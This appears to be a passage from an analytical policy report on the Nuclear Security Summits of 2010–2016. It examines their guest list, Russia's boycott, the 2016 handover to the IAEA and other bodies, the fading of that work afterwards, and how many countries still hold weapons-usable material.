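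Samore told Matchett that he had wanted to focus "on the countries that really count". Holgate described a different aim to reporters on the eve of the summit. She said the organisers could not invite every country with a nuclear connection and had looked for a representative mix of regions, of states with and without nuclear weapons, and of large and small nuclear programmes (Varadarajan, 2010, *Nuclear Security Summit opens in Washington*). She later told Matchett that they had also wanted "ideological diversity", partly because a varied list would make it easier to explain why some countries were left out.

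The two aims together produced some odd results. Georgia was invited despite having almost no nuclear programme, while Uzbekistan, which had between 100 and 1,000 kilograms of HEU, was not. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania were not invited either, although all three had nuclear power stations and Varadarajan found them on a list of countries holding 10 to 100 kilograms of HEU each. That list may have been out of date, since sixteen countries had given up all their weapons-usable material by the end of 2009. He also thought Niger and Namibia should have been invited because they mined nearly 18 percent of the world's uranium. Their case was weaker, because nobody can make a bomb from freshly mined uranium without first enriching it or using it in a reactor to produce plutonium.

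Holgate defends the selection on the grounds that the participants held more than 98 percent of the world's weapons-usable material. This is true but explains little about who was invited. On the 2025 estimates, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states alone hold about 96 percent, so the other 48 participants added only two or three percentage points. A state's share of the world's stock is also a poor guide to the danger of theft. Uzbekistan held less than a tenth of one percent of the total as HEU, but even the lowest estimate of that stock would be enough for two bombs at 50 kilograms each, if the enrichment was high enough.

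South Korea corrected some of the omissions in 2012 by inviting Hungary and Romania, along with Azerbaijan, Denmark, Gabon and Lithuania. Eurasia Review's *NSS In Retrospect* complains that the newcomers were all NATO allies except Gabon, which had earned its place with a new nuclear regulator and progress on export controls. Azerbaijan was not a NATO member either, but the other four were. Uzbekistan was never invited but still did work that the summits promoted. It sent its HEU back to Russia, and by the 2016 summit the United States counted it among the countries that had none left.

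### Iran's rival conference

The United States deliberately left out Iran, North Korea and Syria because they were not complying with their international obligations, according to NTI. At the time, the Security Council was considering new sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. Cuba, which was also on bad terms with Washington, was absent too. Matchett accepts that the United States may have had practical reasons to exclude countries whose aims differed so much from its own. She finds it harder to justify leaving out Portugal, Bulgaria and Belarus. Bulgaria had wanted to attend, and Belarus had given up Soviet nuclear weapons in the 1990s.

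A week before the first summit, Iranian officials announced that its outcome would not bind any country that had not been invited. The commitments made in Washington were voluntary, so they did not legally bind the participants either. Iran also invited about 60 countries to its own conference in Tehran on 17 and 18 April 2010, days after the Washington summit. Its slogan was "Nuclear Energy for Everyone, Nuclear Arms for No One". Foreign Minister Manouchehr Mottaki said the Washington summit had been about protecting nuclear material, while the Tehran conference would stress disarmament. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad wanted the IAEA to suspend countries that possessed nuclear weapons, especially the United States.

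Two days before the conference opened, 35 countries had said they would send delegations. China, India, Pakistan and Russia, which had all taken part in Washington, sent officials. Their presence did not amount to support for Iran, and the Russian deputy foreign minister used his visit to ask Tehran to do more to calm international concern about its nuclear programme. The conference had little effect on nuclear security, but it showed how easily a government could combine the complaint that the United States had chosen the guests with the complaint that it was avoiding disarmament. Both complaints later came up in Vienna.

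### Resentment in Vienna

The organisers had promised that the summits would strengthen the IAEA, which is based in Vienna and has a far larger membership. Matchett argues that the summits also politicised a subject that governments there had previously treated as mainly technical. Her evidence comes largely from interviews with people who had worked on the summits or in Vienna. Holgate, who became US ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, and two diplomats from other countries indicated that the backlash had complicated their work. The sample is small, but Holgate had helped to draw up the guest list and so had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage it did.

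Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and later head of the IAEA, said publicly in 2016 that in Vienna "we cannot mention the Nuclear Security Summit". If anyone did, he said, a delegation that had not been invited would ask why it should take instructions from "a club of 53 nations". Matchett reports in her CSIS article that several governments kept any reference to the summits out of IAEA statements, even when others agreed with the substance. Diplomats also told her that summit countries had become careful not to mention the meetings in their own proposals.

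The resentment also seems to have affected the joint pledges that summit countries published as IAEA circulars so that others could join. Matchett examined three major ones and found that only one had attracted any state from outside the summits. The statement on strengthening implementation did worst, although its supporters had promoted it hardest. Officials involved with it reported "hesitation by some countries" because it came from the summits. When Norway held a conference in June 2018 on reducing the use of HEU, it presented the event as separate from the summits. Its foreign minister assured potential guests that attending would not commit them to all the principles in the HEU circular.

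Some countries had reasons other than protest for not signing the circulars. Many uninvited countries had no weapons-usable material and little reason to study a long list of recommendations for protecting it. Summit participants neglected the circulars too. The dispute over disarmament began before the summits and would have continued without them.

Two comparisons nevertheless support Matchett's explanation. The first is within the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Members that attended the summits, such as Egypt, avoided strong criticism of them, although some pressed for disarmament. Uninvited members led the criticism. The second comparison is with the Amended Convention, which any state could join on equal terms. Neakrase notes that countries outside the summits were among those that ratified it during these years. They were willing to accept obligations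 on nuclear security when the text did not come from a select group of states.

### Did the summits need to exclude anyone?

Matchett thinks most of the exclusion was unnecessary because the summits' most substantive results, the national commitments and gift baskets, did not require consensus. The communiqués did, but she thinks they were already so general that a few more countries could hardly have weakened them. Holgate estimated that only about ten more states would have come if every state had been invited. With 47 delegations, the organisers had already lost most of the advantages of a small group, and ten more would have made little difference.

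Holgate's figure is a guess made after the event, and Obama's popularity in 2010 might have drawn more governments. If the figure is about right, few governments missed a meeting they badly wanted to attend, and much of the resentment must have been about the principle that one country could decide who mattered. An open invitation would have removed that complaint with little downside.

The organisers feared "spoilers", governments that would attend to obstruct agreement or change the subject. Samore also considered negotiations among large numbers of states "a less efficient way to do business". These concerns were most reasonable in 2010. Gift baskets did not exist until 2012, so every joint text at the first summit needed every participant's agreement, and a single hostile government could have held it up. Even the invited countries quarrelled over disarmament until days before the 2012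 summit, and if Iran had attended, there might have been no communiqué.

But fear of spoilers does not explain the absence of Portugal or Bulgaria, both NATO members. After 2012 it was also a weaker reason for keeping others out of the baskets. The hosts could have limited the leaders' meeting and still let any government help draft and sign a joint pledge from the beginning. Instead, they asked outsiders to add their names only after the texts were finished.

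Matchett recommends that future initiatives admit any state willing to subscribe to a set of principles. *Minilateralism and effective multilateralism in the global nuclear order* (Dee, 2024), a study of small groups of states working on nuclear weapons between 1970 and 2020, gives an example. The United States founded the Proliferation Security Initiative with about ten partners in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, and 111 states have since endorsed its principles. Even so, the Initiative meets in confidence, and Dee finds that outsiders tend to distrust groups of this kind, most of which were started and are led by nuclear-armed states. Such groups have struggled to win wider support for their proposals in established organisations. Dee also describes groups of mostly non-nuclear states that gain legitimacy by working within those organisations and choosing members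 from several regions. The nuclear summits also included states from several regions, but an American president had chosen them and the meetings took place outside the IAEA.

### Russia withdraws

Russia attended the first three summits. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov represented it at the third, held in The Hague in March 2014, the month Russia annexed Crimea. In mid-October Moscow told Washington that it would take no part in preparing the fourth summit, and at the end of the month it skipped the first planning session. *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting* (Reif and Horner, 2014) reports that Russia was the only one of the 53 countries to do so. In *Russia Plans Nuclear Summit Boycott* (The Moscow Times, 2014), diplomats described a Russian note saying that the boycott applied to the summit itself.

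The Foreign Ministry published its reasons on 5 November in a commentary carried by TASS, the Russian state news agency. It said that countries had fulfilled most of their earlier pledges and that the summits' political agenda was practically exhausted. It objected more strongly to the American preparations for the 2016 meeting, in which five working groups would draft plans for the IAEA, INTERPOL, the UN and two voluntary groupings, the Global Partnership and the Global Initiative. The ministry called this outside interference in organisations that had more expertise and their own democratic procedures. It also accused Washington of giving special rights to the three countries that had already hosted summits.

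Mikhail Ulyanov, who headed the ministry's arms control department, later explained this second objection in remarks translated in MEMRI's *Russia Boycotts U.S.-Hosted Nuclear Security Summit* (2016). Each country could choose only one working group, he said, while the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands could follow and influence all five. He added that uninvited countries might see the plans as an attempt by a small group to impose its agenda on much larger organisations. On the last day of the 2016 summit, Lavrov repeated that the participants had been unequal, according to TASS's *Lavrov*.

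Some of these objections had merit. Officials from several countries told Reif and Horner that others also disliked parts of the process. Bradley and Jacobson (2014) report in *Russia to Boycott 2016 Nuclear Security Summit* that Russia also complained that the United States claimed a leading role without having ratified the Amendment or the nuclear terrorism convention. The United States had ratified neither in 2014, but it ratified both the following year, and Russia still boycotted the 2016 summit.

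The other complaints would have been more convincing if Russia had stayed to negotiate. Holgate replied that planning meetings existed to settle such objections, and a European official said that new proposals were already under discussion and "nothing is set in stone". The final action plans were voluntary and covered what countries would do as members of the five organisations, so they did not give the organisations orders. Russia had also attended three earlier summits with the same kind of guest list, so the exclusion of other states had not kept it away before.

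The wider conflict with Washington probably mattered more. Tobey thinks that sanctions and mutual recrimination over Ukraine and Syria had left the Kremlin unwilling to attend "an American pet project". But the annexation of Crimea in 2014 cannot be the whole explanation. Kenneth Luongo, president of the Partnership for Global Security and a former adviser at the US Department of Energy, told Reif and Horner that Russia had begun to reduce its nuclear security cooperation with the United States in 2013.

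### The end of most joint work in Russia

Since the 1990s, American money and experts had helped to protect Russian nuclear sites. The two governments dismantled most of this cooperation in stages.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | A narrower agreement replaced the old Cooperative Threat Reduction agreement and ended work with Russia's Ministry of Defence |
| March 2014 | The United States suspended its part in the joint working group on nuclear energy, and the two sides stopped signing new contracts |
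| December 2014 | Congress withheld $92.3 million for security work in Russia, and Russian officials ended most of the work with Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation |
| October 2016 | Russia suspended an agreement on nuclear research and ended another on converting its research reactors |

At a meeting in a Moscow hotel in December 2014, Russian officials told the Americans that Rosatom would no longer accept their help with security upgrades at a number of sites, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015). Arms Control Today's *White House Reviewing Nuclear Budget* (2015), citing US budget documents, reports that work stopped at eight Rosatom sites with weapons-usable material before the upgrades were complete. Joint maintenance of earlier improvements also ended, and the Americans lost access to Rosatom's facilities. A US spokesman said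 that Russia would pay for the remaining work itself, but without that access the United States was less able to check whether it did.

Each side blamed the other. In Interfax's *Russia’s Rosatom ready to continue nuclear safety cooperation with US* (2015), Rosatom pointed out that Washington had suspended the working group first, and said it would resume cooperation on equal terms. Some American politicians also wanted to stop the work. Reif and Davenport's *Future of Some U.S.-Russia Work in Doubt* reports that the House of Representatives had passed bills restricting it over the Obama administration's objections, but that a Senate subcommittee wanted to spend about $50 million more on the wider programme than the administration had requested. The Americans had therefore weakened the arrangement before Russia ended most of it.

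Some work was still going on in January 2015, when Bunn listed it in the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*. American experts were helping Russia's civilian regulator improve its rules and working at a few sites outside Rosatom's control. The largest of these sites, the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, held hundreds of kilograms of HEU. Bunn considered Russian nuclear security dramatically better than in the 1990s but thought thieves could still exploit serious weaknesses. He wanted the two countries to replace aid with an exchange between equals. As an example of what the United States had already gained, he noted that Russian experts had found a fault in American accounting software that could make nuclear material disappear from the records.

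The two countries also continued to bring Soviet-supplied HEU back to Russia from third countries. By early 2015 they had returned more than 2,100 kilograms from 14 countries and extended the programme to 2024. In September 2014, weeks before Russia announced its boycott, they helped remove HEU from Poland and Kazakhstan. The returns may have survived because, unlike work inside Russia, they neither gave Americans a view of sensitive sites nor cast Russia as a recipient of aid. Cooperation on converting Russia's own reactors was harder to sustain. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States and ends reactor conversion* (2016) records the end of the agreement on this work six months after the last summit.

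### The last summit without Russia

Russia, which boycotted the 2016 Washington summit, holds nearly half of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material. On 2025 estimates, the 52 states that attended would hold only about 50 percent of it, instead of the 98 percent the organisers had cited. Tobey calls Russia's absence "a severe blow" and lists the dangers to Russian stocks, including budget cuts, corruption and organised crime.

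The immediate loss was smaller than one would expect from these figures. Russia had already stayed out of nearly all the gift baskets, and the summits had produced no specific requests for the military sites that held most of its material. Its most useful contribution, taking back Soviet-supplied HEU, did not depend on attending the summits, and Poland's last HEU left under that programme a few months after the Washington summit. The end of joint work with Rosatom probably did more harm to security inside Russia than the boycott did, because it stopped physical improvements at particular sites.

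The boycott mattered more after the summits ended. The main product of the 2016 meeting was the set of action plans for five organisations and initiatives. Russia had a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, belonged to the IAEA and INTERPOL, and co-chaired the Global Initiative. It had endorsed none of the plans and was free to oppose them in any of those bodies, alongside the governments that had never been invited.

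Luongo had said in 2014 that the summit might achieve more without Russia, which he said had been "extremely negative" at the previous two. The 2016 results give this some support. Groups of states signed four more baskets than in The Hague, China and India backed the implementation statement, and Japan agreed to ship more plutonium to the United States. But China may have backed the statement because of direct talks with Washington, and the joint communiqué was no stronger than before. Other governments still weakened its sentence on leaders' responsibility, so Russia had not been the only country holding the summits back.

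## The planned ending in 2016 and the handover to standing institutions

When the leaders met in Washington in 2016, they had already agreed that this summit would be the last. Their final communiqué, published by the Obama administration as *Joint Statement—Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communique* (2016), announced the end of the process "in this format". Obama called the meeting a "transition summit", according to Kile. During the preparations, officials had divided the unfinished work among existing organisations, and Russia gave its objections to that plan as one of its reasons for not attending.

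### Why the leaders stopped

Many participants were tired of the summits. Holgate writes in her essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues that "summit fatigue" clearly drove the decision to end them. Belgium's sherpa, Werner Bauwens, had attended all four with four different Belgian leaders. Tobey quotes him comparing the mood to tourism: "I have seen it. I have done it." The narrow agenda probably made this worse. Leaders at a G7 meeting can turn to whatever is urgent that year, but the nuclear summits covered the same technical subject every time.

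The series also had a limited purpose, to push through decisions that officials could not make alone, and by 2016 governments had made many of the easier ones. Tobey points out that summits are rarely both regular and finite. An open-ended series can commit governments to a lasting process, and a single conference can create urgency. The nuclear summits did some of both, but the urgency was bound to weaken with repetition.

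Obama was due to leave office in January 2017. The communiqué does not give this as a reason for ending the summits, but his popularity had drawn many of the leaders in 2010, and no other host could count on attracting leaders in the same way.

Finally, the American organisers had promised from the start to strengthen existing institutions, not replace them. A permanent summit would have confirmed the fears of diplomats who saw it as a competitor to the IAEA. Ending the summits let the organisers keep their promise, but it also removed the only meeting at which presidents and prime ministers had to account for their countries' progress.

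Some outside experts wanted to keep more of the summit system. NTI's *High Level Political Engagement to Strengthen Nuclear Security Beyond 2016*, a paper written before the last summit, recommended that a core group of countries, including at least the 35 that had signed the statement on strengthening implementation, continue to meet, mainly through their sherpas. The governments chose a looser arrangement, keeping the network of officials but opening it to any country that shared its goals. They left the remaining work to institutions with their own members and rules.

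### The five action plans

In 2016 the leaders approved an action plan for each of the five organisations in the table below, with 137 commitments in all. Governments made these commitments only as members of the organisations, so turning a plan into an organisation's policy could require the agreement of Russia or of countries that had never attended a summit.

Kutchesfahani and colleagues looked at the first two years of work.

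| Plan for | Main aims | Work reported by July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Better implementation of Resolution 1540 and the nuclear terrorism convention, with help for states that lack the necessary laws | A new Security Council resolution in 2016 and a meeting in December 2017 for the convention's tenth anniversary |
| IAEA | Regular ministerial meetings, more guidance and less use of HEU | Three peer review missions, ten new online courses and detection equipment for major public events |
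| INTERPOL | More sharing of police information on nuclear smuggling | Work at airports and seaports, and help with detection for five countries |
| Global Initiative | More exercises and closer work with other organisations | More than ten exercises and workshops |
| Global Partnership | More money, more members and better matching of donors with projects | Funding for training, security upgrades and forensic databases |

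The list shows that the organisations remained active, but not that the plans increased their activity. The Global Initiative had been running exercises since its early years, and the IAEA was already offering peer reviews and training. The researchers also didn't check the work against each of the 137 commitments, whereas the Arms Control Association and its partner had checked the national pledges of 2010 individually.

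Ten days after the summit, the nuclear security specialist Miles Pomper wrote in *After NSS glamour, sustainability questions linger* (2016) that the plans largely restated what the organisations already intended to do. NTI also found an important omission in the UN plan. Governments did not use it to promise more information about how they protect material in nuclear weapons, although Resolution 1540 covers that material. NTI had also proposed a gift basket in which the owners of military material would describe their own security measures, but several countries refused to sign it.

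By 2025 the plans had little influence left. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, writes that they lacked the "hoped-for staying power". The Global Partnership had turned mainly to chemical and biological threats. In 2022 the Security Council extended Resolution 1540 and the work of its expert committee to 2032, but disputes among the permanent members have hampered the experts. Officials still discuss practical cooperation, as they did at an information exchange meeting in Austria that also covered the security of small modular reactors (1540 Committee, 2025).

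### The Contact Group

Over six years, the sherpas had built contacts in other governments that the organisers did not want to lose. Through a gift basket, a group of states set up the Nuclear Security Contact Group. Each member would appoint a senior official, and the officials would meet at least once a year alongside the IAEA's General Conference. They were to follow up on the promises made at all four summits, watch for new problems and keep in touch with industry and outside experts. They could also recommend another summit to their leaders.

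Sources differ on the number of founders. Pomper counts 29 countries, while Tobey and Kile count 40. The Obama administration's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action To Strengthen Global Nuclear Security* (2016), the official text of 1 April, names 39 governments as well as INTERPOL and the United Nations. Israel is missing from that text but appears in the list Canada sent to the IAEA in October, contained in the IAEA's *Communication dated 24 October 2016 received from the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2016). With Israel, the total is 40. Pomper's 29 matches neither list and is probably a slip for 39.

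The group held its first annual meeting in Vienna on 23 September 2016, with Canada in the chair, and Jordan later took over. At least seven more countries joined between early 2017 and April 2019, according to letters published by the IAEA. Of these, Colombia, Luxembourg, Qatar and Slovenia had never taken part in a summit. Pakistan, which had signed few of the joint pledges, was the last of the seven to join. The open invitation therefore brought in some states that Washington had left out, though most members were still former summit participants.

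By June 2025, however, Holgate described the group as "moribund". In 2018 she had written that it would be hard to find the right mix of former sherpas, ambassadors in Vienna and New York, and newcomers. Tobey had warned in 2016 that the group would need sustained, high-level attention from the next American administration. A sherpa preparing for a summit could tell a reluctant ministry that the president needed something to announce in March. Contact Group officials had the same promises to pursue but no such deadline, and their authority at home probably declined as the summits receded.

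The group has not reconvened the leaders, and no government has hosted another Nuclear Security Summit since 2016, although its founders expressly left that possibility open.

### Ministerial conferences at the IAEA

The organisers placed their greatest hopes in the IAEA's conferences on nuclear security, which both ministers and technical experts could attend. The agency had held the first in July 2013, while the summits were still going on. Once the summits ended, these conferences became the highest-level regular meetings on nuclear security. They were open to all of the agency's roughly 170 members. Tobey doubted that they could provide the same momentum, because IAEA meetings often turn into dozens of speeches that few other delegates are willing to stay for.

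The second conference, on 5–9 December 2016, was the first test of the handover. American diplomats had spent months urging governments to bring specific pledges, as they had for the summits, and to base the ministers' declaration on the IAEA action plan. Few governments brought new pledges, and most supporters of the summits found the declaration the ministers issued less ambitious than the one from 2013. The Americans also failed to persuade key countries to join the implementation statement.

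In her essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues, Holgate writes that the countries arguing at the conference in Vienna were essentially the ones that had been most active at the summits, and that they took familiar positions on funding, military material and disarmament. Many people had expected trouble because the conference included more than a hundred countries that had not been at the summits. Holgate was the American ambassador in Vienna at the time, so she saw the negotiations closely, but she was also defending a plan she had helped to create.

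The dispute over funding shows why these arguments were hard to settle. The IAEA pays for most of its nuclear security work from voluntary contributions, which came to €47.5 million in 2016, compared with €5.4 million from its regular budget, according to Kutchesfahani and colleagues. Voluntary funding can disappear when donors lose interest. Moving more of the cost to the regular budget would make funding more dependable, but all members pay into that budget, including those that see nuclear security mainly as a concern of rich or nuclear-armed countries.

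The timing was also poor. The conference opened four weeks after the American presidential election, when Obama's officials were about to leave office, so other governments had less reason to do them a favour.

The IAEA had planned to hold these conferences every three years, but the next two took place in 2020 and 2024. In 2020, the ministers again agreed on a declaration. According to Hiroshima for Peace, they supported wider membership of the Amended Convention and looked forward to its review conference the following year. Rafael Grossi, who had recently become head of the IAEA, said in January 2020 that nuclear security after the summits was "perhaps less heroic but no less important". The agency's routine work since 2016 had included training 13,000 experts and giving radiation detection kits to 33 countries, according to Power Technology, a trade news site.

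At the 2024 conference, delegations could not agree on a final statement, and fewer ministers came. Holgate reports that countries that had long resisted a larger IAEA role in nuclear security had become more vocal, blocking agreement on the conclusions and trying to weaken the wording of the agency's existing resolutions. In *The Foreign Service Journal*, she concludes that efforts to use the conferences to continue the summits' "culture of deliverables" have failed.

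Although the 2024 conference failed to produce a text acceptable to everyone, groups of states there agreed on two new joint statements, which the IAEA published as circulars. One concerned the role of nuclear security in the use of nuclear power. This was the gift-basket method. The organisers had tried to transfer both the common declaration and these smaller joint pledges to Vienna, and the pledges proved easier to transfer.

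The next conference is due in 2028.

### The review conference

The summits' supporters could count on one meeting even if enthusiasm faded, because the Amended Convention required it. Article 16 directed the IAEA to convene the parties in 2021, five years after the Amendment took effect, to examine how they were applying the Convention and whether it was still adequate. The original Convention had been reviewed only once, in 1992.

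Nederlof, a former Dutch sherpa, warned in his essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues that much could go wrong before the review. The parties had to decide whom to invite, what to discuss, which rules to follow and who would pay. He suggested a questionnaire about each country's laws and the problems it had met, so that the review would be based on facts. But he expected resistance, because honest answers might reveal that a state was not meeting its obligations. He also feared that politics would take over, as at the IAEA's General Conferences, where delegates had argued about whether to mention disarmament and material in weapons.

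The pandemic delayed the conference, which took place in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022. The parties agreed by consensus that the Convention remained adequate. This result was limited because it added no standards for how well a country must protect its material. Nederlof had thought another amendment very unlikely, because governments were reluctant to negotiate one and had little experience with the rules they had just adopted. But the parties, who include both Russia and Ukraine, reached agreement about a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

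A second conference will follow in April 2027, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026). Under Article 16, a majority of the parties can require further conferences at intervals of at least five years. A few opponents can still block agreement on a final document, but they cannot prevent the conference. The Contact Group never had a comparable rule to keep its members meeting once interest faded.

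### The Global Initiative breaks down

For several years the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism was the most successful of the institutions that took over the summits' work. Its co-chairs, Russia and the United States, continued to support it after they fell out over Ukraine and the summits. NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)* records that the two countries and seven others issued a joint statement on the Initiative's progress a week before the 2016 summit, which Russia boycotted. In 2017 Canada, Slovakia and a UN office organised "Vigilant Marmot", a workshop on nuclear security law. The following year Mexico hosted a field exercise on investigating and prosecuting a nuclear or radiological attack.

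Putin was still sending messages of support in 2019. TASS reported that he praised the members at that year's plenary meeting for getting more countries to join the main treaties, and hoped they would discuss how to make the Initiative more effective. The Initiative eventually had 90 members, far more than the summits had.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the two chairs could no longer work together. The Initiative announced on its website that it was "pausing all official meetings" until further notice, and its working groups stopped too. Joint leadership had protected it from the complaint that it was an American project, which helps to explain why Russia stayed in after boycotting the summit. But it also made the whole organisation depend on two governments being willing to meet. The other 88 members lost their exercises on smuggling and nuclear forensics, although no dispute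 of their own required it.

The United States and Romania then helped create a replacement without Russia. The Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism first met in Bucharest in November 2024, with the support of 29 other partners. Bangladesh Pratidin (2024) lists Canada, Japan, Nigeria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among them. More than 200 people from 63 countries took part, according to Buletin Nuklear Malaysia (2025). There was still demand for this kind of cooperation, but the new forum began with about a third as many supporting countries as the old Initiative had members, and it lacks Russia, which has the most weapons-usable material.

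### Why the momentum faded

One explanation is the move to universal bodies. At the summits, the Americans chose the participants, and a short text on a narrow subject was enough. In Vienna, supporters of the same ideas had to deal with governments that resented the original guest list and with long-standing disputes between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states. Holgate says nuclear security will remain caught in these disputes as long as non-aligned countries consider it a favour to the West or believe disarmament would remove the danger by itself. The 2024 deadlock fits this explanation well.

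This explanation fits the 2016 conference less well if Holgate is right that former summit participants caused most of the trouble. They had also argued about disarmament and military material at the summits, but there their leaders needed a communiqué by the last day and had strong reasons to appear successful. In Vienna, eight months after the last summit, the negotiators were mostly diplomats with standing instructions from their ministries, and a weak declaration would not embarrass any president. Holgate had hoped these diplomats would follow the consensus their leaders had reached. They didn't, which suggests that the leaders' agreement was not very deep.

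Her explanation is also incomplete. In the same essay, she mentions resentment about the "exclusivity" of the summits and Russian efforts to undermine anything that looked like their legacy. Russia had not been at the last summit, but it was a full member of the IAEA. Even if the loudest arguments in December 2016 were among old summit partners, Russia and the countries not invited to the summits could also refuse to agree there.

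The end of the Global Initiative is the clearest evidence that no arrangement could have survived the breakdown in relations between the great powers, and the paralysis of the experts on Resolution 1540 also suggests this. Disputes over war now reach ordinary IAEA meetings as well. In March 2026, the European Union told the agency's Board that Russia's war against Ukraine was endangering nuclear security. In September, Iran's mission in Vienna objected that the Board could not credibly discuss nuclear security while staying silent about "massive aggressions against Iran" (*Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026). Israel and the United States had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025. These new disputes are about real attacks, whereas the old ones were about disarmament, and the designers of the 2016 handover could hardly have prevented them.

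But much of the decline came before 2022 or had little to do with Russia. The ministerial conference disappointed people in 2016, when the Global Initiative was still working normally. The Contact Group faded even though Russia did not belong to it. The Global Partnership continued without Russia after 2014, but its members turned to other threats. Holgate thinks the pandemic contributed by drawing money and attention towards biological dangers. And the parties to the Amended Convention still reached agreement in the first weeks of the war, though on a less demanding question.

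Leaders' loss of attention explains more of these cases than the size of the IAEA or the conflict with Russia. Scott Roecker of NTI writes in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* that governments have moved a subject once handled by heads of state to lower levels of their bureaucracies. Holgate reports that one former summit host, which she does not name, has openly said its focus on nuclear security is over. As early as 2018, she found that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised. The United States, which had supplied much of the money and diplomatic pressure, has been cutting its programmes and staff.

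This was a foreseeable drawback of ending the summits, though continuing them might not have prevented it. A fifth summit would have needed a new host, Russia would probably have stayed away, and many leaders were already bored. Nobody tried holding summits less often, so the effect is a guess, but one every five or six years might have reduced the fatigue while still giving the Contact Group a deadline.

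### What lasted

The most durable results were those that did not need a new political decision every year. HEU removed from a country does not return when the meetings end, and a converted reactor stays converted unless someone undertakes the difficult and expensive work of reversing it. Holgate adds that all new research reactors now run on low-enriched fuel, even though no international rule requires it. Designers have apparently accepted the change, so diplomats no longer need to ask for it.

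Treaty obligations have also survived. The Amended Convention remains in force whether or not governments are still interested in it, and countries are still joining, if slowly. South Africa, which holds civil HEU and has often been sceptical of stronger nuclear security measures, took part in the summits without ratifying the Amendment, then ratified it in 2024. This suggests that a permanent treaty can sometimes stay open long enough for a reluctant government to join.

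Institutions with their own staff and buildings have done fairly well, but they still need money. The IAEA now has a training centre at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, where people practise protecting nuclear sites and investigating smuggling. The centre has trained over a thousand experts from 114 countries, according to the IAEA (2025), and in 2025 it hosted more than half of the agency's international training events in nuclear security. But Holgate reports that the agency is struggling to offer all the courses it had planned. Donors are giving less to its Nuclear Security Fund, and in 2026 the European Union warned of a "significant funding shortfall" in some programmes.

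Peer review missions have become less common. The IAEA carried out only three in 2024, compared with five or six a year before the pandemic. Each mission requires a government to invite foreign experts and prepare for their visit. The signatories of the implementation statement promised to host missions periodically, but the promise set no fixed interval, so governments can easily postpone them.

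Most of the eleven gift baskets that became IAEA circulars are dormant too. In the five years before Holgate's 2025 assessment, only the one on insider threats attracted new countries. She also finds that the idea of requiring "demonstrably competent" security managers, one of the main promises of 2014, has disappeared from international discussion. The World Institute for Nuclear Security still certifies such managers and is gaining members, but it is unclear how many governments require the qualification.

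Outside organisations have preserved some of the contacts that the Contact Group was supposed to maintain. NTI's private discussions among officials, industry and experts, which began in 2012 to support the summits, have continued since the summits ended. NTI's *Participants in 18th Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities Sound the Alarm* (2025) describes a meeting in Addis Ababa in July 2025, the first in Africa. NTI has its own staff and a continuing interest in the subject, so it could hold the meeting without waiting for a new president or prime minister to put nuclear security back on the agenda. It cannot, however, make a government pay for guards or close a reactor.

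## Did the summits make nuclear material safer?

Nobody can directly measure how well the world protects its nuclear material. Known thefts are rare, and governments keep the weaknesses of their sites secret. Researchers therefore count things that ought to make theft harder, such as countries that have given up their material, buildings with better protection, and treaty ratifications. Most of these counts improved between 2010 and 2016. But many had been improving for years before the first summit, and progress on some has since stalled or reversed.

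### Countries with weapons-usable material

Supporters of the summits often cite a fall in the number of countries with weapons-usable material from more than fifty to 22, but the higher figure dates from the early 1990s, well before the first summit in 2010. Kutchesfahani and colleagues give both figures while describing what the summits' commitments achieved, so a reader could easily credit the summits with the whole fall. Davenport's *Obama Hails Nuclear Security Milestone* (2016) gives separate counts for the months of the first and last summits. For later years, Kutchesfahani and colleagues, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* (2023) and Holgate, writing in early 2026, all give 22.

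| Date | Countries with weapons-usable material |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | more than 50 |
| April 2010 | 32 |
| April 2016 | 22 |
| July 2018 | 22 |
| 2023 | 22 |
| Early 2026 | 22 |

Nearly two-thirds of the fall in the number of countries holding the material came before the first summit, but the pace picked up during the summits, from about one country a year to ten in six years. Neakrase reports that only two more countries have given up their material since 2016. Those two should have brought the total down to 20, but the 2016 count may already have left out Indonesia and Poland, which had promised to finish giving up theirs later that year.

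Some slowdown was unavoidable, because nine of the remaining countries have nuclear weapons and were never likely to give up their material. Among the others, ten of 23 countries cleared their stocks during the six years of summits, and two of about 15 did so in the following ten years. The shrinking pool doesn't fully explain such a sharp drop, but the countries still on the list may also have the strongest reasons to keep their material.

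Sources disagree about how many countries gave up their stocks during the summits. Davenport's counts imply ten, Tobey lists 13 plus Taiwan, and Neakrase gives 15. Kutchesfahani and colleagues credit at least eight summit participants, leaving out countries such as Uzbekistan that never attended. Tobey counts places that gave up their HEU, and any that kept plutonium would still be on Davenport's list. Taiwan is also included in the total for 1992–2009, so the sources must be using different dates or minimum amounts.

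According to Kutchesfahani and colleagues, by 2018 no HEU remained in South America, Southeast Asia, or Central and Eastern Europe. Argentina had the last of South America's HEU, and announced at the final summit that it was gone. The claim about Central and Eastern Europe seems to depend on leaving out Belarus, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) still counted among the holders of weapons-usable material in 2023.

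### Quantities and physical protection

On the last day of the 2016 summit, Obama said that governments had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of HEU and plutonium since the summits began, more than enough for 150 nuclear weapons. Tobey gives a little over three tonnes, but he counts only material that went to secure storage in the United States or Russia. Obama's figures work out to about 25 kilograms per weapon. At 50 kilograms each, the same material would be enough for about 75 weapons.

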